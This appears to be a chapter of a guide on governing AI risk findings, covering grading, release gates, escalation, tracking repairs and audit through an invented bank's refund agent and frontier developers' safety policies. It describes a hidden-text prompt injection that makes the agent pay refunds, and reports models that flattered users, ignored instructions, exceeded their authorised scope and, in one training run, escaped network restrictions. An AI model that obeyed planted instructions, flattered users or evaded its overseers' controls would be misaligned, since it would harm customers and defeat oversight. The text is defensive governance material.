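Money and blame can distort grades too. In one of its 2026 bounty programmes, Microsoft paid only for Critical or Important vulnerabilities, which gave researchers a reason to argue for higher grades. Inside a company, the pressure is usually towards lower grades. IIA Belgium warns that overreaction to bad ratings can create fear and blame. Managers who expect to be punished for a high-severity finding will put their effort into disputing it.

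### How to detect grades lowered for a launch

The bank should keep every grade a finding has had, with the date, the reason for each change and who made it. Suppose reviewers lowered ten grades during 12-week reviews, and six of the reductions came in the last two weeks. If the timing were random, the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 400. The explanation may be innocent, because engineers often finish repairs and supply evidence late, but someone should read those six files and check whether the evidence was new.

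Another check is to remove the dates and product names from 20 old findings and have an experienced reviewer grade them again. If the new grades are usually higher, the original reviewers were probably too lenient. If some are higher and others lower, the grade definitions are probably too vague.

Rewriting a finding can also lower its grade. The product team might ask to split one high finding into four medium ones, or to replace "the agent pays" with "the agent could in theory pay". Comparing the drafts will reveal these changes.

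The organisation may even change the scale, especially when findings arrive faster than engineers can fix them. Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was leaving its severity criteria unchanged for now, although larger security updates were becoming normal. If the bank needs to change its definitions, it should do so between launches and regrade the open findings under both versions, so the board can see which ones became less severe only because the wording changed.

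## How findings enter the release decision and how reviewers can escalate

Organisations use a release gate to make the person who approves a release deal with each serious finding before the system goes live. Even a correctly graded finding has no effect on the release if that person never reads it, or reads it and launches anyway.

### What happens at a release gate

Suppose the invented bank must decide whether its refund agent can start handling 1,000 conversations a day. The head of customer-service products proposes the release. The validators, the red team and the compliance department advise in writing. The decision belongs to the head of retail banking, who outranks the product head and answers for the agent's losses.

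The approver needs the validators' report, the red team's report, every open finding with its past and present grades, the product team's response and a plan for switching the agent off. Reviewers should send their reports directly to the approver, because a summary by the product team could soften them. All the documents should name the same version of the agent. If the red team attacked version 7 and the bank plans to launch version 9, someone independent has to confirm which results still hold.

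| Outcome | When it fits | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Reviewers have tested every planned use, and any open findings are low | Employees try the agent on dummy accounts |
| Approve with conditions | The remaining risk is acceptable only within limits | Refunds of up to $50, in English, for 1,000 conversations a day |
| Delay | A particular repair or test could change the answer | The agent's login can still change customers' payout accounts |
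| Refuse | No planned repair would make the use acceptable | The product team wants to remove the refund limit |

The bank should delay the release, because the login's unused permission helps make the hidden-text attack critical. Engineers can remove the permission in an afternoon. Once the red team has retested the agent, the approver can let it go live with conditions.

People tend to forget conditions after a launch, so each one needs an owner and an automatic consequence. A condition such as "improve monitoring" is too vague to check. A better one is that the payment software stops all refunds if staff find more than two wrong ones in a day's sample. The release should also wait if the approver hasn't decided by the launch date, because otherwise a failure to decide would count as approval.

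### A veto or an answer in writing

A critical grade blocks a release, so the second-line reviewer who sets the grades has a limited veto, though the chief risk officer can change the grades. Reviewers only advise on everything else, and an approver can ignore their advice without consequence. The bank can change that by requiring the approver to answer every high or medium finding in writing, accepting or disputing the facts and giving a reason for going ahead.

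Suppose engineers have repaired a high-severity finding, but the red team needs ten days to retest it. Each day of delay costs the bank $10,000 in staff time that the agent would have saved, or $100,000 in all. If the repair has failed and fraudsters exploit the flaw during those ten days, the bank loses $2 million. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance of that loss is above 100,000/2,000,000, or 5%. An approver who launches immediately is in effect claiming that the chance is lower, and should explain why. The red team might put it at 20%. Both estimates are rough, but if the bank records them, it can eventually see whose estimates were more accurate.

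Requiring written answers does little to stop a determined executive, who can give a plausible explanation and launch anyway. It works best where the bank can reverse the damage and learn from the mistake. A veto is better when the harm is irreversible, because an explanation does not help the people harmed. The bank's rules roughly follow this division.

### Who decides at three AI developers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, internal experts draft a report on catastrophic risks and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. After approving the report, they send it with their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term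 Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff submit one document on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards to a Safety Advisory Group. The group can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. The chief executive or a delegate then makes the decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it.

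The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* applies to models that reach a "critical capability level", at which they could cause severe harm without safeguards. The company releases such a model only after a corporate governance body has judged the model's safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

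| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Internal critics, and usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
| Can a reviewer block? | Apparently the officer can, by withholding approval | No | Yes, if the governance body is independent of the product |
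| Who may overrule? | No general rule, though the board and trust must approve some reports | The board | No named person |
| What goes on record | The report, the decision and the internal criticism | The reports to the advisory group, and its decision and reasoning | The safety case |

OpenAI's advisers are in the weakest position. The company's leaders appoint them for one-year terms, choose whether to reappoint them and can decide without them. OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents a committee that fails to meet from holding up an urgent repair, but it isn't limited to emergencies. OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for major releases is useful, but the chief executive does not have to answer each of the group's objections.

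Anthropic does better by sending the internal criticism to the board, since directors can compare the objections with the decision, but they normally receive both only after the decision is made. The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee, and the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months rather than for every release, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

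Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in how they treat the argument that a release adds little risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. At Anthropic, if this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. OpenAI may lower its safeguards after confirming that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must then say so publicly, stay more protective than that competitor and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's rule seems the better check because it moves the decision away from the executives who are competing.

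OpenAI's rules are changing. In the 2025 text of its Preparedness Framework, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, at which a model could cause severe harm in unprecedented ways. When OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*), it already suspected that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. It confirmed this on 1 September. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, explains how the company meets Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

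### Accepting a risk

An organisation can't fix every finding before release. Under risk acceptance, a named person signs for the findings that stay open. That person should be in the first line, because a risk officer who signs alone takes ownership of a risk that the second line is supposed to challenge. The product head wants to launch, so someone more senior should sign for any finding rated above low.

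| Grade | Who may sign at the invented bank | Longest period | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Nobody | None | The function stays off |
| High | The head of retail banking, with the chief risk officer's written agreement | 30 days | Limits that the second line has tested, and notice to the board's risk committee |
| Medium | The head of retail banking | 90 days | Monitoring, with a level at which the acceptance ends |
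| Low | The head of customer-service products | Until the next planned update | An entry in the record of findings |

The hidden-text attack on its own is a medium finding. At 20 attempts a day and a 3% success rate, fraudsters would make 1,800 attempts in 90 days and get about 54 refunds, worth up to $2,700. An executive could reasonably accept that risk while engineers work on a fix. If the attack spreads and the grade rises to high, the acceptance should end immediately, because the executive agreed to a smaller risk.

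This system usually goes wrong at renewal. If the executive renews the acceptance every 90 days, the bank loses about $11,000 a year and has in practice decided never to repair the fault. Each renewal should go to a more senior person, with an explanation of why the repair is late. Accepted faults can also add up. Ten of this size would cost about $110,000 a year, though none would worry anyone on its own. The board could limit the total, say to $50,000 a year for improper refunds.

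A limit like this also gives internal audit something to measure against. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, a head of internal audit who concludes that management has accepted more risk than the organisation tolerates must first discuss it with senior management, then take it to the board if they don't resolve it. Auditors don't have to fix the fault or decide what happens next. But if the board has never stated how much risk it tolerates, executives can dismiss the auditor's objection as a difference of opinion.

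AI developers have published much less about how they accept risks. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate may accept any residual risk, and the framework sets no expiry date on that acceptance. But the company promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working.

### Three releases that tested the rules

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard test results looked good, users in a small trial liked the update, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people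 what they want to hear. OpenAI launched the update and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a few days while someone designed a test for what was worrying the testers, although their unease was vague and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. User approval was also poor evidence that the model wasn't too flattering, because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. The Preparedness Framework would probably not have caught the update, because it tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks.

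Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 *New York Times* report that he had been told Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in late 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. It later acknowledged to the newspaper that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed them. There are still no public minutes or test records to show who knew about the tests or how they affected Bing's users.

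If the account is right, the board had formal authority over releases but no technical means of blocking one. The bank could fix this by having its software block customer traffic to any version without a signed approval. Small trials would need the same check, because an engineer may sincerely believe that a test on a few users isn't a release.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. AFP reported, in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, that OpenAI found the model unreliable and that it frequently ignored instructions. In November OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back.

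This shows that internal tests can stop a major release, but it is weaker evidence that safety reviewers can stop one that executives want. A model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. It also had another model to launch, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on 29 September and said would cost a fifth of Astra's price. The news accounts do not establish whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision or whether anyone senior disagreed. The GPT-4o update was the harder test of reviewers' influence because users liked it, and the reviewers failed to stop it.

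### Training and internal use as gated decisions

A check just before release comes too late for a model that can do harm during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all three policies it compared set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. Anthropic has since narrowed its commitment to delay a highly capable model, mainly to cases where the company has a clear lead or all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe. It can still choose to pause at other times.

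OpenAI used several such stops in 2026. In August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused activities involving Astra that fell short of new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold and that the company reported significant costs and delays. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the workloads met the requirements.

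OpenAI also changed how it handles uncertain cases. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but a model could still act for about an hour before the pause. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control does not shorten the time taken to decide whether to give that order.

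On 20 September a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During that pause, on 28 September, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developer's intentions.

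Continuing a training run needs separate approval, because the run produces a model that did not exist at the time of the first approval. Before the run, a reviewer can check that the network is sealed and that the monitors catch planted violations, but can't test abilities the model hasn't yet acquired. The developer therefore needs further gates during the run and one before any restart. It should also set the limits in advance, because after months of expensive computing, almost any result may look good enough to go on.

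*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) noted that safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power but needed more work before they could substantially inform decisions about AI. OpenAI still calls them an "aspirational north star". It has proposed what should be required, but was still working on a framework to put the proposal into practice. If the team training the model also writes and approves the safety case, requiring one before release will add paperwork but little independent scrutiny.

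Internal use needs a separate decision, because employees may give a model access to company messages, code and the wider internet. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends safety-case review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those the company has already analysed. By the time outsiders read the analysis, the model may have been in use for weeks.

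### Taking a finding past management

A reviewer who is overruled at the release gate needs a way to appeal. At the bank, a validator could take an unresolved high-severity finding to the chief risk officer, who has two working days to respond, and then to the chair of the board's risk committee. The release has to wait during the appeal, or the product team can make the appeal pointless by launching first. To keep reviewers from delaying a launch indefinitely, the bank could allow one pause per finding of up to five working days, which the director hearing the appeal could extend.

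Direct access to the board works best when it is routine. If the head of validation meets the committee chair alone every quarter, asking for a meeting doesn't look like rebellion, and directors learn which objections are unusual. Directors can't investigate every disagreement, so the reviewer should bring the finding, the approver's written answer and a specific request, such as a two-week delay.

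OpenAI's framework lets the board committee review decisions but gives the advisory group no explicit right to appeal to the committee. Any employee can report a suspected breach under the company's policy for raising concerns. Anthropic lets employees report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name, with a choice of recipients. At least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a director must be among the recipients if the complaint is about that officer. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

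These channels mainly handle broken rules. If Anthropic's chief executive follows every step of the policy and reaches a conclusion a researcher thinks is reckless, the researcher may have no breach to report. The internal criticism sent to the board partly covers this gap. Anonymity is also less useful in a small team, where protection from retaliation matters more. The bank has only three validators, so anyone who reads an anonymous complaint about a test the validators ran can probably guess who wrote it.

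Anthropic promises such protection, and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, makes some of it law. The act protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act, they may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate.

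The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send anyone who files a report a monthly update, and inform directors and officers about reports every quarter, except those a report accuses. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

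But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester with doubts about a flattering chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would the bank's validators. A product engineer who notices a real danger may also fall outside these protections if safety isn't part of the job, although other employment laws may help. The act doesn't include outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may report.

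### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three researchers. It told AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* cites a BBC report that OpenAI had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

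Two of the three, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC, 2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. To judge whether the dismissals were fair, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, whether they had an approved way to share it and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people in other jobs. None of this is public. A company needs to protect its secrets, and a leaked description of a model's weaknesses could help criminals. But the dismissals may discourage other staff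 from talking to evaluators, even if they were fair.

The three dismissed researchers had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi. On 16 November OpenAI announced its first four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers objected that the terms made it easy for the company to hide things and fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September. They have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but they know better than most outsiders what an assessor would need to see.

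An organisation can prevent some of these disputes by setting the rules before an outside reviewer arrives. If the bank hires a consultant to test its refund agent, it should list the records that staff may share without asking and name someone outside the product team who can approve anything else within a day. It should also tell staff in writing that answering the consultant's questions within those rules is part of their job.

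## How to track findings to closure

The invented bank's refund agent can go live with medium findings open, so someone has to make sure the promised repairs happen. The bank can track them in a register, a single record of every finding with its grade, its owner, the repair's progress and the evidence for that progress. A finding is closed when someone records a judgement, backed by evidence, that it has been repaired. An engineer's message that the problem is fixed is not enough to close it.

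### The steps and the evidence for each

The hidden-text attack, in which a fraudster plants an instruction in a receipt, could go through the register like this.

| Step | Evidence the register should hold | The hidden-text finding |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The finding, its grade and the log of attempts | Day 0: 12 improper refunds in 400 attempts, graded medium, due on day 90 |
| Owner's acceptance | The owner's signature or a written objection | Day 3: the head of customer-service products signs |
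| Plan | The change, the cause it should remove and the tests it must pass | Day 12: engineers will add a filter that deletes hidden text and blocks documents containing instructions |
| Repair | The number of the new version and a record of what changed | Day 50: the filter is in version 10 |
| Retest | A full log from someone who took no part in the repair | Day 57: the red team attacks version 10 |
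| Closure | The second-line reviewer's signature, reasons and any remaining limits | Only if version 10 passes every test in the plan |
| Watch | Results of later attacks and alerts from live use | The red team repeats the attack on every new version |

An owner who accepts a finding agrees to repair it, which is different from accepting the risk.

The plan should set the closure tests before the repair begins, for the same reason that validators set pass marks in advance. The second-line reviewer should approve the plan.

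Whoever retests a repair must not have designed it, so if a red teamer suggested the filter, a colleague should attack it. If the attack works again after closure, the bank should reopen the old finding with its original date, because a new entry would make an old problem look recent.

Owners should not be able to extend their own deadlines. An extension means running a faulty system for longer, so someone with the authority to accept that risk should decide. The head of retail banking has already accepted the hidden-text finding for 90 days, so a first extension should go to the chief executive and any further one to the board's risk committee. For a high finding, even the first extension should go to the committee. A critical finding needs no extension, because the function stays off until the repair passes. Owners should submit each request before the deadline, explain the delay and include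 the second-line reviewer's opinion on whether to tighten the agent's limits in the meantime.

### Retesting the refund agent

On day 57 the red team repeats the original attack 400 times against version 10, and none succeed. If the true success rate were still 3%, the chance of this result would be 0.97^400, or about 1 in 200,000, so the filter has clearly lowered this attack's success rate.

The rule of three from the validators' tests gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 3/400, or 0.75%, on the success rate. At 20 attempts a day, that would mean at most about 55 improper refunds a year, compared with 219 before the repair. To support a rate below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 attempts with no improper refund. These take less work than the validators' 3,000 conversations, because software can check whether the agent paid the refund, so nobody has to read the replies.

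But all 400 attempts used the receipt that the engineers had in front of them when they wrote the filter, so the filter may recognise that wording and little else. Running the same attack another 2,600 times would give a more precise estimate of how often that receipt gets through, but fraudsters will abandon it as soon as it stops working.

The red team therefore writes 20 new variants, which the engineers have not seen, and tries each 50 times. It moves the instruction into a photograph, splits it across two documents, translates it, or asks for a change of address instead of a refund. Nineteen variants never work, but the other, in Portuguese, works 9 times out of 50.

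The 0.9% success rate across all 1,000 attempts is misleading, because a fraudster who discovers the Portuguese version will use only that version and will succeed 18% of the time, six times as often as with the original attack. The team should report each variant separately and keep the finding open. Even if all 20 variants had failed, up to about 14% of similar variants could still work, assuming the 20 were a random sample of what fraudsters would try. They are not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

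The validators also need to check for side effects when they retest. They give versions 9 and 10 the same 1,000 valid requests with honest receipts. Version 9 wrongly refuses 20 and version 10 refuses 50, because the filter treats phrases such as "keep this receipt for your records" as instructions. If customers send 4,000 honest receipts a day at full volume, the repair would wrongly refuse another 120 people a day to prevent fewer than 220 improper refunds a year. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 involved a similar trade-off.

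Version 10 therefore fails, and the chief executive extends the deadline to day 120. The engineers try a different design, in which a separate program extracts the date, amount and shop name from each receipt, and the language model receives only those fields. The red team targets the shop name, the only field where an instruction might still fit. It tries 60 new variants 50 times each, and all 3,000 attempts fail. Wrong refusals return to 2%.

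The reviewer can close the finding on this evidence, but should record that the evidence covers only receipts. The 0.1% bound applies only to a mix of attacks like the one tested. The bank should repeat the whole set of attacks whenever it changes the language model or the extraction program.

### The London Whale and an unfinished action plan

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held positions so large that other traders nicknamed one of its staff the London Whale. Reviewers had noticed a weakness in the office's new risk model but approved the model before the weakness was fixed.

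The model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. In January 2012 the bank went over its VaR limit. Managers temporarily raised the limit because they expected the new model to produce a lower figure, according to *CIO Task Force Update*, the bank's presentation from that July. An independent Model Review Group approved the model in late January.

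The *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, published in January 2013, found that the reviewers knew staff were calculating VaR by hand in spreadsheets, and had called the process error-prone. The reviewers' action plan required the office to automate the calculation, but they had no good reason to think the office could do so in time. Neither the reviewers nor the office's risk staff checked whether it had. The reviewers had also asked for only limited comparison of the model's estimates with actual results. The task force saw some evidence that they had hurried because the office wanted the model quickly.

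After losses mounted, a reviewer rechecked the model in May and found that the software was not using the calculation method the group had approved. This made little difference to VaR, but it prompted a closer look that uncovered a more serious mistake, which Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes as a formula error that lowered VaR. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. Halving every change makes the portfolio look about half as volatile as it is. The task force could not establish exactly how much the error reduced VaR or when it entered the spreadsheet.

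The new model produced an average VaR of $67 million for the first quarter of 2012, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The bank later restated the figure as $129 million using the old method, so the new one had cut reported risk by 48%. The formula error does not explain the whole reduction, because the two models also differed by design. Investors had little chance of noticing, since the bank did not mention the change when it announced its results in April. The two methods had also both given $60 million for the first quarter of 2011.

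### How far to blame the model

The lower figure mattered because it relieved pressure on the VaR limit while the office was still buying. The office had built most of its positions by 23 March, when its managers stopped the trading. With the old model, the managers would at least have had to defend further breaches of the limit.

But they had many other warnings. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Another of the bank's models projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, close to the eventual loss, but a senior risk manager dismissed the result. The SEC, the US securities regulator, also said that the unit meant to check the traders' valuations was ineffective.

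Using the model removed one obstacle to a bad strategy, but the strategy did not come from the model. Managers who had already raised the limit once and disregarded so many other breaches might well have raised it again. They could not have predicted a $6 billion loss from the old method's $129 million either, though the two figures are hard to compare because VaR covers one day and the loss built up over months.

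JPMorgan's task force is more convincing on how the model review failed, because its account embarrasses the bank's own reviewers. The Senate subcommittee is the better source on what senior managers knew. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the task force's work an inside job and pointed out that its view of Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, matched Dimon's own. Dimon's managers also had an interest in an explanation that partly blamed a spreadsheet.

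The refund agent's approval should expire if an action attached to it is late. JPMorgan's reviewers could have approved the spreadsheet model for only 60 days, after which the office would have had to return to the old model. Someone would then have had to check on the automation by April.

### Measures for the board

A committee of JPMorgan's board also recommended more systematic reporting on model approvals, significant model risk and matters that regulators had told the bank to fix, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the SEC. The committee did not prescribe specific metrics. A board could start with the five below, but managers can improve all five without fixing anything.

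| Measure | How someone could game it | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue critical findings | Lower the grade to high before the report | A list of all grade changes since the last meeting |
| Age of open findings | Close old findings and enter them again as new | Ages counted from the first discovery of the fault |
| Findings with repeated extensions | Agree one very long deadline at the start | Days beyond the standard time for the grade |
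| Reopened findings | Stop retesting, or record each recurrence as a new finding | The number of closed findings retested, and a search for repeated causes |
| Risk acceptances past their expiry date | Renew them all just before the report | The number of renewals and total time since the first acceptance |

At the invented bank, the number of overdue critical findings should always be zero. If it isn't, someone is running a function that should be switched off, and the directors should ask why before they discuss anything else.

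Average age is especially easy to misread. Suppose the bank has six findings that are each 300 days old. If reviewers add 24 findings that are 20 days old, the average falls from 300 days to 76, although nobody has repaired anything. The board should see the age of the oldest finding in each grade.

A few reopened findings are a good sign, because they show that someone is still testing old repairs. If none are reopened year after year, it is more likely that nobody is checking than that the repairs all worked. Directors could also ask how many faults customers or outside researchers found before the bank's own reviewers did, because that number is harder for managers to control.

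Boards can also link pay to repairs. JPMorgan's board delayed the vesting of Dimon's options on two million shares for up to 18 months, partly to see the bank's progress on repairs after the loss. Such a link gives a chief executive a strong reason to finish repairs, but also to have them declared finished even if they aren't. It should be safe only if the people who judge closure don't work for that executive, or if the board has someone independent check a sample.

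### A public record of what a developer did

AI developers rarely publish what became of individual findings, but there is a public record for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. METR, one of the outside reviewers of OpenAI's attempt to make the model as dangerous as possible, made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It later published its own judgement of how OpenAI had dealt with them.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's judgement |
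|---|---|---|
| Check the reliability of ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran the models | Implemented |
| Train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA | Added procedures containing deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Plot how biology and cyber results change with more computation per answer | Published the plot for one test | Implemented |
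| State the skills, data and computing power assumed for attackers with few resources | Described its assumed attacker | Implemented |
| Separate refusals from a lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
| Give clear criteria for the "High" risk level | Explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

METR was fairly generous in counting the recommendation as implemented, since it had asked for plots for both biology and cyber tests and found only one. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who can spend millions of dollars on computing, which is not a low-resource attacker. At the bank, a second-line reviewer should close only the half of a finding that the owner has fixed.

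The missing criteria matter more than the other items. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model was below "High", but a reader can't check this without knowing where "High" begins. ProtocolQA was especially important because OpenAI's o3, an earlier model close to the threshold, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still fell short of experts at debugging procedures after the extra training, which supports OpenAI's conclusion but does not show how large the margin was. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had set them.

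OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the clarification of the criteria among the recommendations the company implemented. OpenAI thus counted the item as done, while the organisation that asked for it did not. A register should record the finder's judgement on whether an item is done and keep the owner's as a comment.

Even the number of recommendations adopted is unclear. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting 9 of its 17 recommendations, but in the model card, nine refers to urgent recommendations from all the outside reviewers. METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on further tests, and one of three requests for information. The one suggested safeguard was not adopted. A public list of each recommendation, its source and its outcome would have prevented this confusion.

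OpenAI also set the terms of the review. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain, so a high completion rate shows little about how the company handles more demanding fixes. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, and its confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to approve the text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it did remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers drafts confidential. Readers would need to know those differences to see how OpenAI had responded to the criticism.

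### Findings that nobody can fully repair

Some weaknesses come from how language models work. The bank's engineers can stop one attack through receipts, but the agent still reads customers' messages, and nobody can show that it will resist every manipulative wording. The AI Security Institute has repeatedly found new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which suggests that developers have the same difficulty.

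If the bank leaves "the model can be manipulated" in the register as an ordinary finding, it will stay overdue indefinitely and people will learn to ignore it. Closing it would falsely imply that the weakness had been fixed. A better approach is to close the finding for each specific attack once its fix has passed testing, and to give the general weakness a separate status, such as "open, with limits". Executives then have to accept the remaining risk and renew that acceptance as they would for any other risk.

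Limits on use are the most dependable substitute for a repair, because they can work even when the attack is new. The bank could let the agent pay a total of $500 a day based on uploaded documents and send all further requests to staff. Its losses from forged or manipulated documents would then be at most $182,500 a year, however good the fraudsters are. Some honest customers would have to wait for an employee, and the bank would have to pay for the staff. It would also have to enforce this limit in the payment software, as it does the $50 limit.

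Monitoring is a weaker substitute because it helps only after something has gone wrong. It is adequate for improper refunds, where a day's delay would cost at most $3,000 even if the attack had spread. Irreversible harms, such as the leak of a customer's medical bills, have to be prevented, so the agent should have no access to those bills. The bank should also test the monitoring by planting fake attacks and timing the response. If staff take four days to notice, the likely loss is four times as large, and the grade may need to rise.

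A developer can use neither substitute once it has published a model for anyone to download. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to comply with nearly all unsafe requests without making it perform worse on general tests. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add safeguards to a downloadable model or withdraw access after release. Testing the retrained model was a sensible response to a weakness OpenAI could not repair, but the tests had to be right before release.

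The bank can still change its agent, so it should set out in advance which events would end the current acceptance and require a new decision. These should include a new language model, a higher refund limit, access to another kind of customer data, and any attack that gets past the limits, even if the loss is only $50.

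## How internal audit checks the whole process

The register of findings at the invented bank shows which repairs the second line has judged complete. Internal auditors check whether those judgements were sound. They also examine the earlier reviews, including the validators' tests of whether the refund agent works. They check whether the validation happened, whether it covered the right systems, whether the validators were independent and whether their work changed any decision.

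| Question | Where an auditor at the bank could look | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reviews take place? | Test logs, with dates and versions | A signed report with no log behind it |
| Did they cover the right systems? | Payments to software vendors, compared with the inventory | The bank pays for a language model that is not in the inventory |
| Were the reviewers independent? | Bonus letters and job histories | A validator helped to design the agent |
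| Did they change any decision? | Drafts, approvals and launch dates | Every launch goes ahead on the original date and terms |

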